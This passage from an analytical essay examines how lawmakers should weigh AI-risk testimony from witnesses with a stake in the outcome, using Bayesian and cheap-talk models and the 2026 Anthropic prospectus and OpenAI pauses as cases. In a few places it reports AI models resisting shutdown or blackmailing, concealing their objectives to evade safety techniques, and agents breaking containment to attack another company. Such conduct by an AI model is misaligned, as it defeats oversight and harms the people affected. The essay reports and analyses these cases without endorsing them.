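The legislator may know that a witness has a stake without knowing which conclusion benefits the witness. Suppose half of such witnesses profit from alarm and behave as above, while the other half profit from calm and warn with probability 0.5 if the risk is serious and 0.05 if it is not. On average, the probability of a warning is then 0.7 if the risk is serious and 0.325 if it is not. The ratio of these probabilities is about 2.2, so a warning raises the legislator's estimate that the risk is serious to 19%.

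| Witness | Chance of warning if the risk is serious | Chance of warning if it is not | Likelihood ratio of a warning | Estimate after a warning | Estimate after no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 47% | 2.4% |
| Profits from alarm | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 14% | 2.7% |
| Profits from calm | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 53% | 5.5% |
| Has a stake of unknown direction | 0.7 | 0.325 | 2.2 | 19% | 4.7% |

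The 19% is much closer to 14% than to 53% because the warning is also evidence about the witness's interest. People who profit from alarm give most of the warnings, so if a witness whose interest is unknown gives a warning, there is an 87% chance that the witness is one of them.

A legislator who ignores which way a witness's interest runs might believe all conflicted witnesses half as much as others. After a warning she would settle at about 28%, halfway between 10% and 47%. That is twice the correct figure if the witness profits from alarm, and little more than half the correct figure if the witness profits from calm. A larger or smaller discount would not fix this, because a warning from the witness who profits from calm should move her further than one from the disinterested expert.

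The direction of a witness's bias depends on the claim as well as the person. Amodei's company gains if lawmakers fear open-weight models, which compete with its own, and loses if they fear Claude. A witness's interests also change over time. When Altman said little about AI's dangers to the Senate in May 2025, OpenAI wanted capital and light rules. Listeners should have treated him as a witness who profits from calm, and so lowered a 10% estimate to about 5.5%, not 2.7%.

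The probabilities in the table are all illustrations. Estimating them properly would require many cases in which experts spoke about AI and the truth later came out, and for catastrophe there are none. Work on sponsorship in other fields gives a rough idea of how much an interested witness's claim should change an estimate. Although smoke is harmful, 94% of affiliated authors called it harmless. If all of them would have said so had it been harmless, hearing one say it would have lowered a 10% estimate that smoke was harmful only to about 9.5%.

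If the witness who profits from alarm were certain, rather than 90% likely, to warn of a real danger, the estimate after her warning would rise only from 14% to 16%. If her chance of a false alarm were 30% instead of 60%, it would rise to 25%. The most useful question about an alarming witness is therefore how likely she would be to give the same warning if there were no real danger. For a reassuring witness, it is how likely he would be to sound calm if the danger were real.

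The starting estimate matters just as much. A legislator who starts at 1% should reach only 7.5% after the disinterested expert's warning, while one who starts at 50% should reach 89%, so they could vote differently even if they agree completely about the witness.

### Cheap talk and vague answers

Real witnesses can say more than "danger" or nothing, and they can anticipate the discount. If lawmakers subtract ten points from every estimate from a campaign group, the group can add ten points. Economists study this problem with models of cheap talk, meaning statements that the speaker can make without expense or penalty and the listener cannot check. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled an informed sender advising a receiver whose decision affects them both. Their theorem is that in equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy alone,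 the sender reports only the range in which the truth lies. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found errors in the proof and gave a correct proof of the same theorem.

The usual textbook case applies easily to a hearing. Suppose the right strictness for an AI law lies somewhere between 0 (no law) and 1 (a complete halt). Only the witness knows where, and the lawmakers think every point is equally likely. The lawmakers want the right strictness, while the witness wants a law that is stricter by an amount *b*, her bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the law that passes and the law it wants.

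Lawmakers could not believe an exact answer from the witness. If the right strictness is 0.5 and her bias *b* is 0.1, she wants 0.6, so she would say 0.6 if they trusted her numbers.

She can credibly say something coarser. Suppose she says "low" when the truth is below some point *m* and "high" when it is above. Lawmakers who hear "low" choose the middle of the lower range, *m*/2, and those who hear "high" choose the middle of the upper range, (1 + *m*)/2. For the witness to have no reason to lie, she must be indifferent between the two words when the truth is exactly *m*. Her preferred law at that point, *m* + *b*, must then lie halfway between the two laws:

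*m* + *b* = (1 + 2*m*)/4, which gives *m* = 1/2 − 2*b*

With a bias of 0.1, the split between "low" and "high" comes at 0.3. Lawmakers pass a law of strictness 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". If the truth is 0.29, the witness wants a strictness of 0.39, which is slightly nearer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so she honestly says "low" even if no one checks her answer or punishes lying.

As the bias grows, the split moves down, and at *b* = 1/4 it reaches zero. The witness would then say "high" whatever she knew, so her testimony would convey nothing. Dean (2017) shows in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides, that in the uniform case an equilibrium with *p* different messages exists only if 1/*p* is greater than 2*b*(*p* − 1). Three messages need a bias below 1/12, or about 0.083, so a witness with a bias of 0.1 can use at most two. A witness with a bias of 0.01 can use up to seven.

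So honest but biased advice is vague, though it can still be quite useful. In the example, the two-word answer removes 63% of the lawmakers' expected squared error, while an unbiased witness limited to two words could remove 75%.

One of the two messages is also vaguer than the other. When a witness wants a law stricter than is right, "low" covers only the bottom 30% of the scale and "high" covers the other 70%, so her reassurance is more precise than her warning. When a witness wants a law that is too lax, "low" covers the bottom 70%, so his warning is the more precise message. By this logic, a chip seller who calls the risk of catastrophe low has told lawmakers little, even if he puts it at 0%.

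The model also casts some doubt on the demand for numbers at the New York hearing, where Julie Menin pressed four developers to quantify the worst case. A number from a company with a substantial bias might have been no more informative than OpenAI's statement that 1% was already unacceptable. But a witness who is hiding a test result will also avoid specifics, so a committee can't tell from a vague answer alone whether the witness is being honest.

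Lawmakers can get round this limit by asking witnesses for comparisons. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2006) note that the condition about the size of the bias applies to communication along a single dimension. A policy director who wants every rule to be weaker may have no particular reason to misreport whether biological or cyber misuse is the greater danger, so lawmakers could learn which is greater even if they learn little about how serious either one is. This fails when the witness has a stake in the ranking, as OpenAI or Anthropic would if a committee asked them to rank open-weight models against their own.

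Experts who don't care which law passes have a version of the same problem. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models an expert who wants only to look accurate, and whose reputation depends on both her report and what later happens. She typically doesn't report exactly what she has seen and can credibly convey only part of it. A researcher whose private evidence points to a 30% risk, in a field where most people say 5%, might say 10% because an unusual forecast that fails would embarrass her. For extinction, events won't settle her reputation during her career, so her colleagues' opinions probably matter even more.

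The model assumes better conditions than those in real hearings. In it, lawmakers know the size and direction of the witness's bias, and the witness has private knowledge that is relevant to the right decision. Developers do know more than lawmakers about test results and security, but their advantage in forecasting extinction is much smaller.

### The use of a biased adviser

An interested witness can sometimes be more useful than a neutral one. In a 1985 article in The Journal of Politics, Randall Calvert examined how a rational decision maker should use imperfect advice. He found that under reasonable conditions she should engage in selective exposure, preferring sources that lean the way she does, even if they are no easier to consult than others and she takes no pleasure in hearing them.

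The earlier numbers help explain this. Suppose a legislator will vote for a strict law only if her estimate of a serious risk exceeds 15%, and it is now 10%. The witness who profits from alarm can't change her vote, because his warning raises her estimate only to 14% and his silence lowers it. The witness who profits from calm shares her current inclination against the law, but if he warns of the risk, her estimate rises to 53% and she votes for the law.

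The opposite holds for a colleague who starts at 30% and already favours the law. If the witness who profits from calm offers no warning, the colleague's estimate falls only to 18%, which is still above the threshold. If the witness who profits from alarm sees nothing to worry about, it falls to about 10% and she changes her vote. In both cases, the useful interested witness is the one whose interest matches the legislator's inclination, because testimony against that interest could change her vote.

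Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied Calvert's reasoning to foreign policy. She argued that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser alerts a leader to a proposal's harmful consequences in a way that a neutral adviser cannot. The table supports her argument for the witness who profits from calm, whose warning raises the estimate to 53%, compared with 47% for a disinterested expert's warning. The table does not support it for the witness who profits from alarm, whose silence lowers the estimate to 2.7%, compared with 2.4% for a disinterested expert's silence. An unexpected warning or silence is especially informative only when the witness would almost never give it by mistake.

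Calvert's result is also easy to abuse. A committee chair who invites only friendly witnesses can claim to be waiting for one of them to surprise him, but that justifies his choice only if he would notice the surprise and change his mind. In an experiment presented at Caltech's *Ulric B. and Evelyn L. Bray Social Sciences Seminar*, people chose between two information sources with opposite biases, then guessed which of two states of the world was true. The researchers varied whether the better source was biased towards or against what the participant already believed. Participants often chose badly, and the most common mistaken rule was to always pick the source that leaned towards their existing belief. Legislators who follow the same rule will choose the better source only when it happens to lean their way.

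### Hearing opposed interests

Lawmakers often try to counter bias by inviting both sides. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) tested the belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They assumed the information is verifiable, so the parties can omit it but not forge it.

A single interested party may be enough to reveal the truth if its information is verifiable and the decision maker is sufficiently sceptical. Suppose a regulator knows that each developer has tested its model and holds a danger score from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very dangerous). If the regulator assumes that any developer withholding its score got a 5, developers that scored 1 to 4 will publish, because the assumption is worse than the truth. Only scores of 5 stay hidden, so the regulator's assumption is correct.

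The regulator has to know that the test exists, what the scores mean and which results would benefit the developer. Officials could not have been sceptical about Anthropic's incidents on government websites before they knew that the company was reviewing its test transcripts. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition generally isn't sufficient either when the decision maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, but that it helps when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. A rival that knows which tests developers run can tell a committee what is missing from another company's presentation, which the committee might never discover on its own.

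In *A model of expertise* (2001), Vijay Krishna and John Morgan studied the harder case of cheap talk, in which the experts can lie. A decision maker consults two experts one after the other. Consulting the second never helps if both are biased in the same direction, but always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. A single round never reveals everything the experts know, but an extended debate in which they can rebut each other may.

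If two witnesses both want a law that is too strict, the second has little reason to correct the first one's exaggeration, and the first knows it. If the second wants a law that is too lax, he will expose any exaggeration he can, so the first will be more careful.

These results depend on the decision maker's powers. *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise*, a later paper in an American Economic Association journal, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, a second expert can help even if equally or more biased than the first, and the decision maker prefers experts with equal biases to experts with opposite ones. The benefit comes partly from her ability to commit in advance to an "element of surprise" in how she uses their advice. A legislative committee would struggle to make such a commitment because its members change and vote as they like, so Krishna and Morgan's advice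 seems the better guide to a hearing.

The witnesses' interests also have to conflict on the point at issue. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports and Nvidia wants looser ones, so if a committee asks both about smuggling, each has a reason to challenge the other's claims. If it asks them how much AI will raise productivity, both gain from a high estimate, so the panel can look balanced even though neither has a reason to dispute an inflated figure.

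More advice helps lawmakers even less when they do not know who is biased. Thordal-Le Quement's *The (Human) Sampler's Curses* models a decision maker who pays to consult experts one at a time, some of them unbiased and others wanting to push her decision as high as possible. The biased experts imitate the unbiased ones so that she will stop asking. She can end up worse off when more experts are available, when experts are more trustworthy on average, or when consulting them costs less. A lobbyist who gives a committee a moderate-sounding briefing may likewise be trying to keep it from consulting anyone else.

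Having more witnesses can also discourage each of them from speaking. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, found that when disclosing verifiable information is costly, each party may reveal less because others are revealing something, and the person receiving the information can be worse off when there are more parties. Publishing a test of biological risk costs a developer money and brings bad headlines, so a developer might leave it to its competitors. When concealing or falsifying information is costly instead, the parties can encourage each other to reveal more.

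### Witnesses who share a stake

A legislator can use Bayes' rule to multiply likelihood ratios from several witnesses only if their statements are independent of one another, given whether the risk is serious. If five witnesses who profit from alarm all warn her and she applies a likelihood ratio of 1.5 for each, her estimate rises from 10% to 46%. Ten such witnesses would raise it to 87%.

That would be badly wrong if the same stake caused all the warnings. Suppose that in 60% of the cases where the risk is not serious, the whole industry stands to gain from a new law and all its executives warn together. Once the legislator has heard the first warning, the fifth is certain, so it adds no evidence. The correct estimate after five warnings, or ten, is still 14%.

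Most real cases fall between these extremes. Suppose two disinterested experts each give a warning with a likelihood ratio of 8. If they reached their views independently, the two warnings would raise the estimate to 88%. But suppose that half the time the second expert adopts the first one's view, perhaps because they share a funder, a mentor or a reading list. After the first warning, the chance that the second expert also warns is 0.9 if the risk is serious and 0.55 if it is not. The second warning therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6, and the two together raise the estimate to 59%.

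Neither expert in that example has a stake, and the calculation treats shared evidence the same way as shared money. Four researchers who all rely on one published account of the attack on Hugging Face provide roughly one observation of it, even if their employers are rivals. Russell, Bengio, Toner and Cotra have all had ties to Open Philanthropy but do different work, so their agreement should count as more than one opinion but fewer than four.

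The same applies to reassuring testimony. Several venture capitalists who oppose a state bill may have invested in the same companies, and trade associations often speak for the same members. The length of a signature list, on either side, reflects how well it was organised. A legislator can learn more by asking what each signatory knows that the others do not.

Disagreement within a group that shares a stake is stronger evidence than agreement. If nine venture capitalists oppose a safety bill and a tenth with a similar portfolio supports it, their shared interest can't explain his view. He may have another motive, such as an investment in a testing company, but he is the first of the ten to call.

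### Likelihoods nobody can observe

The legislator has to guess how often a witness would warn of danger if AI were safe. Two senators can therefore apply Bayes' rule correctly to the same testimony and reach very different conclusions. A senator who considers Amodei as reliable as the disinterested expert would raise the probability of danger from 10% to 47% after his warning. A colleague who thinks Amodei would warn 90% of the time if there were danger and 85% of the time if there were not would raise it only to 10.5%.

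A legislator with strong opinions can also use the method to ignore people she dislikes. She can assign a low ratio to a witness because of what he said, then present the small change in her estimate as the result of a calculation. Writing down the likelihoods before the witness speaks is a partial safeguard, because she then has to decide in advance how much his reassurance would lower her estimate and how much his warning would raise it.

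Giving a range is more honest than giving a single figure. If the witness who profits from alarm might give false alarms at any rate from 0.3 to 0.8, the estimate after his warning would be between 25% (at 0.3) and 11% (at 0.8). The dispute over his sincerity affects a legislator's vote only if her threshold for acting lies inside that range. If she would act at 5%, or only at 40%, her vote is the same whichever rate is right.

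A witness's record on checkable claims can narrow the range of reasonable discounts. Huang's assurances that Nvidia's chips were not reaching China turned out to be false, which is a reason to think he is more likely to sound calm when something is wrong. This is weaker evidence on his forecasts about catastrophe, which might be mistaken for reasons unrelated to sales.

Even a supposedly disinterested expert may be biased. *The Quality of Expertise*, a paper in behavioural economics, argues that decision makers should expect experts to be systematically biased because anyone who decides to research a question believes the research will be fruitful. People who choose to study AI catastrophe probably think there is something there to find, and people who build AI products probably think they will work. These beliefs can bias both groups without anyone paying them. The table's likelihood ratio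 of 8 for a disinterested expert is therefore probably too high for many university researchers.

### Ignoring interested witnesses altogether

If a committee responds to these uncertainties by disregarding every witness with a stake, it sets their likelihood ratios to 1. This is a strong assumption, because it means that a developer's safety director is exactly as likely to warn senators about a safe model as about a dangerous one. The committee would also lose the most valuable statements in the table, such as a warning from a witness who profits when people are not worried about AI.

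Ignoring witnesses can even make their testimony uninformative. Dean points out that every cheap talk model has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the sender chooses messages at random and the receiver ignores them. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone. If lawmakers treat every company statement as noise, companies have no reason to make their statements informative, and the lawmakers' assumption will prove correct.

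Dismissing interested witnesses might make the committee's forecasts only a little worse, but the committee would lose most of the testimony available on security, incidents and test results at the developers.

### Evidence that can be checked directly

A witness's interest is a reason to discount claims that rest on her word, but not evidence that others can examine directly. If a former employee hands over security logs, their contents are the same whether she hates the company or owns its shares. The regulator should check that the logs are genuine and then weigh them on their merits.

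The introduction to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes the two kinds of communication that most economic theory covers. In one, the speaker can withhold verifiable information but cannot lie about it, while in the other, the speaker can say anything without penalty. Most testimony mixes the two. Suppose a chief executive says that his company's model passed a biological safety test and that AI will therefore be safe. An independent laboratory could repeat the test, but only his judgement supports the conclusion that AI will be safe, so the discount should fall on that conclusion.

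Even when evidence can be verified, someone has chosen which parts of it to show. Suppose that a test flags 70% of dangerous models and 7% of safe ones, a likelihood ratio of 10. If an advocacy group runs the test once and the model fails, a legislator who thought there was a 10% chance that the model was dangerous should raise her estimate to 53%, whatever she thinks of the group. If the group ran ten independent tests and reported only the one failure, the result is much weaker evidence, since about 52% of safe models would fail at least one test in ten. The ratio falls to about 1.9 and her estimate should be 18%, even though nothing in the report is false. A developer that ran ten tests and published only the one its model passed would mislead her in the opposite direction.

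So even when a result is genuine, the regulator has to ask how many tests the witness ran and what happened in the others. A witness with good evidence should want her to be able to find out. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) models a sender who gathers information in secret and has only a limited ability to misreport it. The receiver is as sceptical as possible of the sender's claims, yet learns everything the sender has found. The sender benefits when claims are easier to verify, because verifiability works much like a binding promise to be honest. A developer whose model really is safe would benefit similarly from letting outsiders see all ten results.

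## Statements that cost the speaker something

When lawmakers can't check a claim, they can look at what the speaker gave up to make it. A costly signal is an act or statement that would require too great a sacrifice from someone who did not mean it. In the economist Michael Spence's classic 1973 example, a degree can show an employer that a worker is able even if she learned nothing useful, as long as less able workers find studying harder. Even a large sacrifice reveals nothing about sincerity unless sincere people would make it and insincere people would not.

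A statement against interest is one that harms the speaker's own position if people believe it. American courts usually exclude second-hand statements, but the federal rules of evidence admit some from people who are unavailable to testify. One ground for admitting a statement is that it was so damaging to the speaker's finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if she believed it.

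A personal sacrifice makes a conflicted witness's warning more credible, but it may still be less credible than a disinterested expert's. In the earlier example, a witness who profits from alarm warns in 90% of cases where the risk is serious and 60% of cases where it is not. Suppose she is sincere as often as a disinterested expert would be, in 80% and 10% of cases, and gives the other warnings for gain. A sacrifice that deters four in five of the insincere warnings, and none of the sincere ones, leaves warnings in 82% and 20% of cases. The likelihood ratio rises from 1.5 to 4.1, and a legislator who starts at 10% should move to 31% instead of 14%. If the sacrifice deterred every insincere warning, the legislator should move to 47%, the same as for the disinterested expert, but no higher, because a sincere witness can still be mistaken.

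The test is whether someone who did not believe the claim would have accepted the same loss. Jacob Coxon's forfeiture of Anthropic shares passes this test fairly well. Companies are harder to judge because customers, investors or regulators may compensate them for their losses.

### Anthropic's prospectus

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its Form S-1, the prospectus in which a company describes itself and its risks before selling shares. Risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put the section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing and 50,400 in the filing of quantum-computing company Quantinuum. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common.

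Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company shared this concern. It also warned that models might resist shutdown or resort to blackmail. This is an unusual disclosure, and a company that tells investors its product might end humanity seems to be making a statement against its own interest.

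A company that warns of AI risk in its prospectus gives up much less than it appears to, because securities law penalizes the omission of material facts. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, contains a false statement of material fact. They can also sue if it omits a material fact that the rules require or that readers need to avoid being misled. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Buyers do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, and the company can't escape liability by showing that it was careful.

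Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). If its offering documents had left out the danger of rogue models, a model had then caused a disaster and the shares had fallen to $50, buyers in the offering could have claimed up to $33 a share. That is about $32 billion on an $81 billion sale, less any part of the fall that Anthropic could trace to other causes. A few paragraphs of warning remove most of that potential liability. They also help defend the company's optimistic forecasts, because courts are less likely to find a forecast misleading if specific warnings came with it.

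Leaving the extinction warning out of the filing would have been especially risky for Anthropic, because Amodei had publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, and a buyer's lawyer could have quoted him. Even an Anthropic director who thought the idea absurd would have wanted the warning included. The warning therefore fails the test as evidence about extinction.

The State of AI had predicted that Anthropic would describe the danger as regulatory, reputational and legal risks to its business. Anthropic instead named the danger directly, which was slightly more candid than its lawyers might have preferred, but it gave up little by doing so.

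Liability also gives companies good reason to overstate dangers in a prospectus and to get facts about themselves right. An investor who buys because a company hid a risk may have a case, while one who stays away because the company exaggerated a risk has bought nothing and has no claim. Anthropic disclosed that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It also said that the models write a growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its safety research. These claims concern the company's present operations and a court could test them, so legislators should give them more weight than warnings of "existential" risk.

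In the draft that reporters saw in September, Anthropic called its safety work "resource-intensive" but did not give its cost, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Earlier that month, the company had disclosed that safety work used about 6% of the computing power for its AI research in a sample week in July.

### What investors and policymakers heard

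Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the filing on his blog, thezvi, and concluded that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He found that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and tried hard to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. He also thought it understated how much Anthropic would pay for safety. Mowshowitz takes extinction seriously and wants developers to say so plainly, so he is likely to notice mild wording.

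| Subject | To investors, in the prospectus | To policymakers and the public |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Advanced AI "could" pose existential risks | Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% |
| Rogue systems | Models could take harmful actions "at scale without human intervention" | Swarms of agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months |
| AI that builds AI | Central to the business plan, which would lose to rivals without it, on Mowshowitz's reading | A main reason to slow down |
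| Slowing down | Only if the whole industry joins, on Mowshowitz's reading | Developers "must" slow, and the law should require it |

The two versions are consistent. A company can believe that automated AI research is dangerous and also that the company will fail commercially without it. Still, a senator who had read only Amodei's essays would not have learned how heavily Anthropic's plans depended on the research Amodei wanted to slow.

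The difference in tone may mean that Amodei exaggerates to lawmakers, who can't sue him over a forecast, or that Anthropic softened the danger for people whose money it wanted. Hubinger, the Anthropic research leader who had publicly backed Coxon, was much blunter than the filing. He put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to Fortune (2026). His statement had no evident legal purpose and could have embarrassed his employer weeks before its share sale, so it is better evidence of what people at Anthropic believe than the filing its lawyers drafted.

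### Senator Moreno's letter

Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wrote to Amodei on 5 October, after the press reported the draft prospectus. He said he did not understand how Amodei could ask Americans to invest their savings in Anthropic while warning them that its product could lead to their extinction. *'Panic-inducing'* (Stan, 2026) reports that, as evidence of an "alarmist approach", Moreno cited Coxon, Hubinger, and a remark by Amodei that he agreed with Coxon on far more than he disagreed. Moreno wanted Amodei to talk about national security instead. He also noted that investors were discussing a valuation of close to $2 trillion, about 42 times the company's revenue.

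On purely financial grounds, an investor choosing between Anthropic's shares and a savings account can ignore the risk of extinction, because both would be worthless afterwards. Mowshowitz made the same point about the company's shares and its bonds. A smaller disaster would affect the choice, because lawsuits and bans would hurt Anthropic much more than other investments. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research, an investment research firm, said the more immediate concern was whether misbehaving models would stop the company from growing. A warning about extinction may therefore frighten investors less than a warning about the next hacking incident, which is another reason to think it does the company little harm.

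The moral question is whether anyone should raise money to build something that might kill its investors. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, put it less bluntly when he described Anthropic as asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety. This is an objection to building the technology at all, and the developers' reply comes at the end of this section.

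Warnings do carry political risks for the speaker. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker argued that Amodei's warnings had helped to fuel a backlash against data centres (*Anthropic's Dario Amodei defends AI warnings*, The Indian Express, 2026). Amodei replied that he had discussed risks and benefits about equally, and he blamed the backlash on a general loss of trust in companies and governments. If Baker is right, the warnings hurt Anthropic, which planned to spend $518 billion on data centres and chips. But the backlash also hurts Anthropic's rivals, and only Anthropic gains a reputation for candour from the warnings.

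### OpenAI's pauses and postponed listing

Actions can require a greater sacrifice than statements. OpenAI paused part of its training in August 2026, and in September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. According to TheWrap, Brockman said the company had also moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work around August. This was a real sacrifice because it left fewer engineers to build products, though OpenAI is the only source for the figure.

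Someone who thought extinction was nonsense might well have paused too. OpenAI's agents had just attacked another company, and carrying on as usual would have risked a second attack, lost customers and worse treatment in court. The pauses show that OpenAI took its containment failures seriously, but they are much weaker evidence of its beliefs about superintelligence. Regulators showed OpenAI little leniency in return. In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company, alleging that it had failed to contain its experimental systems. OpenAI disputes this.

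In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did poorly in safety evaluations. It probably lost customers as a result. In his review of the prospectus, Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was clearly the best model available and would remain so at least until OpenAI released version 6.2. That mention of 6.2 suggests that OpenAI had skipped a version rather than halted the series. But a model that fails safety tests may also be a poor product, since few businesses want an agent that ignores its limits, and releasing it after the summer's attack would have invited lawsuits. The decision is still good evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a launch, which should matter to a legislator whatever she thinks of extinction risk.

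OpenAI had filed confidentially in June to sell shares to the public. By November it had ruled out doing so that year, citing safety. It is hard to tell what this cost OpenAI, because it still plans to list eventually and could raise the money then. It also had ordinary reasons to wait. A prospectus would have had to describe the attack, the pauses and the legal exposure, and buyers would probably have paid less.

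Altman discussed Anthropic's listing the day before its shares began trading. Asked whether Anthropic's approach was safe, he said he did not know, and that he thought Anthropic did not really know what OpenAI was doing either. He called for more caution and shared standards. His doubts were reasonable, but a rival's share sale was also a convenient time to raise them.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

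The delay Amodei announced on 30 November moved the start of pretraining from November to January. It is a better candidate for a costly signal than OpenAI's pauses, because Amodei said no incident had prompted it. The Business Times reported that he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. METR had found that month that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, a six-week delay lost about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have the year before.

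Anthropic lost less than that in practice. It continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei acknowledged would make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). It also used the delay to fix more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its systems and to move sensitive training onto isolated computers. A developer that cared only about profit would want some of that work done anyway, because its most valuable asset is the model, which could be stolen. It would be less likely to move dozens of engineers from making models more capable to safety and monitoring, as Anthropic did.

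Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Products that earned money still came out on schedule, including new versions of two leading models ten days before the shares began trading. The post also points out that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay, telling investors in its October filing that it had recently put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month".

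This earlier disclosure may mean that Anthropic turned a routine risk factor into a display of leadership once the sale was over. It also suggests that the company did not delay training for publicity, since it would then have had little reason to bury the news among 93 pages of risks while trying to persuade people to buy. The filing is better evidence than the essay that a delay took place, because false statements in a prospectus carry liability.

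The rise in the shares that day is weak evidence that investors rewarded the delay. Tech Trenches also notes that the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading, which forced funds that track them to buy the shares. Still, Anthropic completed its record share sale after disclosing the delay. Another possible reward was goodwill in the AI safety community, whose criticism of the company was mounting, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

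Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make later models more capable, compared with the 60 to 90 days he wanted the law to require of everyone. This suggests, roughly, that Anthropic would accept less than a quarter as much delay alone as it would if its rivals had to wait too. A sincere company might choose the shorter wait because a longer one could hand the lead to someone less careful, but a company that wanted credit for caution without giving up much might choose it too.

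That year Anthropic also refused to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February Trump directed federal agencies to stop using its technology. The defence department then designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August a district court largely sided with Anthropic, but in September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation. If Anthropic had only wanted to look principled, it could have done so without losing as much business. The refusal shows that it will give up business for some of its commitments, but it is only indirect evidence of what its leaders believe about extinction.

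### Promises that developers withdrew

A promise to stop requires no sacrifice until it has to be kept. In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety framework from 2023, Anthropic pledged not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures. Amodei and his colleagues could point to this pledge as proof that they would make sacrifices for their beliefs.

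On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed its earlier pledge on pausing development. Under the replacement, the company would consider a pause only if it both led the field and faced a material risk of catastrophe, according to Memorandum. If it were in second place, it could therefore carry on however dangerous its models became. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion in the same month. The timing does not prove that investors asked for the change, but it makes the old pledge poor evidence of sincerity, because Anthropic benefited from the pledge's effect on its reputation and then dropped the obligation as it became more expensive.

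Anthropic had loosened its policy before. In 2023 it promised to define ASL-4, the fourth of its AI safety levels, by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with third-level protections, but without having published the detailed warning signs that the original commitment called for. Anthropic answered that it had revised the outdated 2023 policy in October 2024, and that the current version did define capability thresholds for the fourth level. SaferAI, which grades developers' risk management, had cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 after that revision because the new version replaced measurable limits with vaguer ones.

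Anthropic's conduct in 2026 was more cautious than the new policy suggests. Amodei wrote on X that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. The delay was longer than the one in November and began the month the company dropped the pledge. Legislators should therefore judge developers more by what they do than by their written policies, whether their conduct is more or less cautious than those policies. Voluntary restraint also depends on the people in charge, who may choose differently next time.

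In an open letter to Altman, Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Senator Bernie Sanders recalled OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" if its AI reached a "critical" threshold, until strong safeguards were in place. He argued that the time had come and told all three to pause. OpenAI could reply that its pauses were the halt it had promised. Outsiders would find it difficult to prove a breach because the company itself judges when safeguards are strong enough.

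Other commitments depend on what rivals do. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's willingness to slow down is one of these. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI. Many of them presumably held shares that could lose value in a slowdown, so the letter ran against their financial interest. But each signature had very little effect on the outcome, and none of the signers had to slow down while waiting for the government.

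### Why developers keep building

Many critics find it most telling that the companies have not stopped. They argue that someone who really thought a product had a one in four chance of destroying humanity would not make it. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who accepts that Anthropic's staff are sincerely worried but calls the company hypocritical because its participation "makes it okay for anybody to build AI". Albergotti, who has covered the industry for years, also believed that Amodei was not faking his concern.

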